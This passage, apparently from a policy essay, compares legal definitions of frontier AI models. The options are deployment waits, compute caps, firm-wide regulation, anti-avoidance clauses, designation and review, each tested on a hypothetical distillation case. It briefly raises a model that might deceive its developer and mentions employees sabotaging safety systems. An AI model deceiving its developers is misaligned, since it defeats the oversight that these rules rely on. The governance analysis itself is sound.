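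In the test case, the proposal would delay the research without preventing it, because it requires a period of testing but no passing score. It would probably not cover the student at all. The large model would have completed its wait by May, and the student, which is weaker than its teacher, would not be "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete the wait, so the developer could put the student into its agent the same day.

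Patel's version would disrupt the developer's plan much more. Selling an agent built on the student would presumably not count as releasing the large model, so the developer would have to offer the large model itself to the public or stop using it to build a successor. Brinton had made a similar proposal eight days earlier in *If it's not safe for the public*. Patel argues that a company's safeguards, if too weak for public use, are also too weak for a model that builds the next one.

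That argument is persuasive for a model that might deceive its developer, but less so for one that obeys everyone. An obedient model could be dangerous in the hands of a stranger who wants a biological weapon but fairly safe among a few hundred vetted researchers. Still, the proposal addresses a real problem, which is that a developer can avoid release-based rules by keeping its best model to itself. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives a related warning against delaying public release unless development and internal use are delayed too.

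Another option is to cap the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider such a cap about as good as a wait, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since the cap slows research immediately and the wait has longer-term benefits. A cap also doesn't depend on which checkpoint the researchers use.

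### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company's size the trigger. In the sample clause in their Carnegie Endowment paper, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered companies would have duties about how they train, test, guard and use their models. The paper leaves open how strict those duties should be.

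If the developer in the test case spent $3 billion in 2026, this clause would cover the company before it finished the large model. The regulator could ask about the research in February, the distillation in May and the agent in September without having to show that any of them was a release. None of the other options covers all three stages as easily. The clause would also cover a start-up that had raised $3 billion and sold nothing, which California's revenue test exempts from most duties.

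Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a valuable training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might have one model that is very capable but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker one that knows a lot about them. Each might look acceptable in its own report, but the two could be dangerous together.

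They compare AI with banking and medicines. Once a factory has shipped a pill, the manufacturer's later mistakes don't usually make that pill more dangerous. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, which is one reason financial law often regulates the whole firm. A hosted model is more like a bank's product, since its developer can retrain it or weaken its monitoring at any time.

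Part of the case against compute thresholds is that they require many technical decisions, such as whether to count failed training runs. But a spending threshold requires similar decisions. The sample clause covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of broad, human-like ability, and a company's accountants would have to decide which salaries and chips that includes. A group could also stay under the threshold by splitting $1.8 billion equally between two subsidiaries, so the final law would need to add up the spending of affiliated companies. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes training compute as relatively easy to define, measure and verify.

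A spending threshold would miss a cheap copy. If an outsider spent $50 million distilling the large model through fake accounts, the student model could be as dangerous as the developer's own, but the outsider's spending would be far below the $1 billion threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects to rules that treat models with identical capabilities differently, which a trigger based on the company would do by design.

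The dentists' supplier and the university group would have no duties. The needless burden would fall on harmless work inside large companies, such as a small translation model at a firm that also trains frontier models. Lawmakers could limit this by making the duties depend on the risk of each project, but they would then have to define risky models after all. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements should still concern particular models, and discuss a hybrid in which a model triggers duties for the whole company.

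### A clause against avoidance

*Regulatory Arbitrage* (Fleischer, 2010) describes how lawyers exploit gaps between a deal's economic substance and its legal treatment. Restructuring a deal usually makes it less efficient, so companies do it only while the regulatory saving exceeds that cost. An anti-avoidance clause reduces the expected saving, because officials may ignore the new structure and apply the rule anyway.

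American tax law has a well-known anti-avoidance rule. Where it applies, a transaction counts for tax purposes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving tax. An AI law could similarly disregard an arrangement if one of its main purposes was to escape a safety duty. The developer would then have the same duties as it would have had without the arrangement.

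In the test case, the result would depend on the developer's reasons. If the developer had told engineers in an internal email to keep the student under 10^25 FLOP to avoid writing a safety report, the regulator could treat the agent as a way of supplying the large model. But small models are much cheaper to run, and the developer would probably have distilled the large one even without an AI law. In that case, the clause would not apply, although the danger to the public would be the same. Fleischer's point about costs adds to the problem, because a bank had to set up a conduit to avoid capital rules, whereas a developer that already distils its models for commercial reasons can get under a compute threshold at almost no extra cost.

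The clause's best feature is that it doesn't affect most people. The dentists' supplier and the university group, for example, aren't avoiding anything. The main burden would fall on honest developers with models near a threshold, who would have to keep records of their business reasons and could not be sure a court would believe them.

A regulator also needs to hear about new delivery arrangements. Thiemann and Tröger suggest that financial supervisors talk regularly to the lawyers, auditors and consultants who see new structures early. AI regulators could do the same with cloud companies and outside evaluators, though many of them depend on the developers for business or access.

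### Designation by a regulator

Officials can also name a model or a company that the general definition missed, as the EU can with models and an American council can with non-banks. Of the six choices, this one relies least on prediction, because officials decide after seeing the product. If tests in October 2027 showed that the agent was unusually good at breaking into computers, the regulator could designate the student model in November. The duties would begin about two months after the first sale, and they would not cover the research unless officials had learned of the large model through another rule.

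The dentists' supplier would probably never hear from the regulator. The burden falls on companies that might be designated but can't tell in advance. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper from ARI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, complains that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. A statute can reduce this uncertainty by listing the criteria, setting a deadline and allowing an appeal, but each also gives companies more to challenge in court.

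*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses two limits on how American agencies can define terms like "frontier model". Courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and under the major questions doctrine an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political importance. Congress should therefore say so in the statute if it wants an agency to add models below a compute threshold.

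### Scheduled review and expiry

*Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025), which the research institute LawAI wrote for a Californian policy group, warns that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. It recommends giving a body the job of updating them, along with the information and expertise to do so. It also recommends periodic reviews and a clause that states the law's purpose. An official who changes a threshold can then cite the clause to show what the number was meant to achieve.

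A review date would not help in the 2027 test case. If the first review were in January 2028, the researchers would already have used the large model for eleven months and customers would have had the agent for four. The review might then lead to a better rule for the next model. Reviews burden hardly anyone except the companies that have to learn the new version.

An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the law lapses unless they renew it. This helps remove rules that no longer work, but it also helps opponents, who only have to prevent a vote, and a good law can lapse by accident. The main US law on sharing information about cyberattacks expired in September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress didn't restore it until November. A developer that expected a safety law to lapse in a year might postpone the expensive parts of complying with it.

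The Center for Data Innovation wants the definition of a frontier model to evolve with capabilities. It cites the AI Act, which compares models with the most advanced ones. This comparison stays current without an amendment but stops covering older models that are still dangerous.

### The case against anticipation

Legislators could also write a narrow rule for current products and amend it when those products change. A broad definition imposes burdens as soon as it takes effect, even though the change it is meant to cover may never happen.

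Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an early 2025 Texas bill that would have required paperwork from companies that used AI in important decisions about consumers. It defined such a decision as anything with a material effect on access to services or opportunities such as jobs. A small business advertising a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm would choose who saw the ad. A court might have rejected that reading, but a cautious owner would have had to pay a lawyer or stop using the software.

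Lawmakers who try to anticipate changes can also guess wrong. Around 2023, they expected models to become more capable mainly through larger pre-training runs. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators found this convenient because such runs needed scarce chips and energy that governments could track, and because researchers could roughly predict how capable the resulting model would be. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that performed better when given more time to work on a problem. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it almost certain that o1-mini was below California's proposed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so a law aimed at the next generation of models could have missed one already on sale.

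How quickly a rule can be amended depends on the institution that amends it. The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and they became law in July 2026. That is quick for the EU, but developers release new models faster. An agency can move faster than the EU did. BIS's rule on remote access to chips, for example, took effect the day it was issued.

An American alternative is a *self-regulatory organisation*, an industry body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers, as a framework that keeps pace with its industry. Lawfare describes a version for AI in which the rules would bind every frontier developer, with appeals to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body, or that its rules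 would stifle development. Lawfare argues that careful design can address both concerns.

Amendment works best when officials can see the problem and there is still time to fix it. If the agent in the test case turned out to be dangerous in October, the developer could change or withdraw it while legislators worked on a better definition. Amending the law faster would not help with published weights, because nobody can recall them. It would not help much with the research in February, because officials would have no reason to amend the law for a model they didn't know existed. Kwon and Casper call this problem circular because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel.

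Requiring companies to report large training runs and the first internal use of a model would break that circle, and legislators would not have to predict how companies will sell AI. Compliance would cost very little for a company that trains one or two such models a year and nothing for the dentists' supplier.
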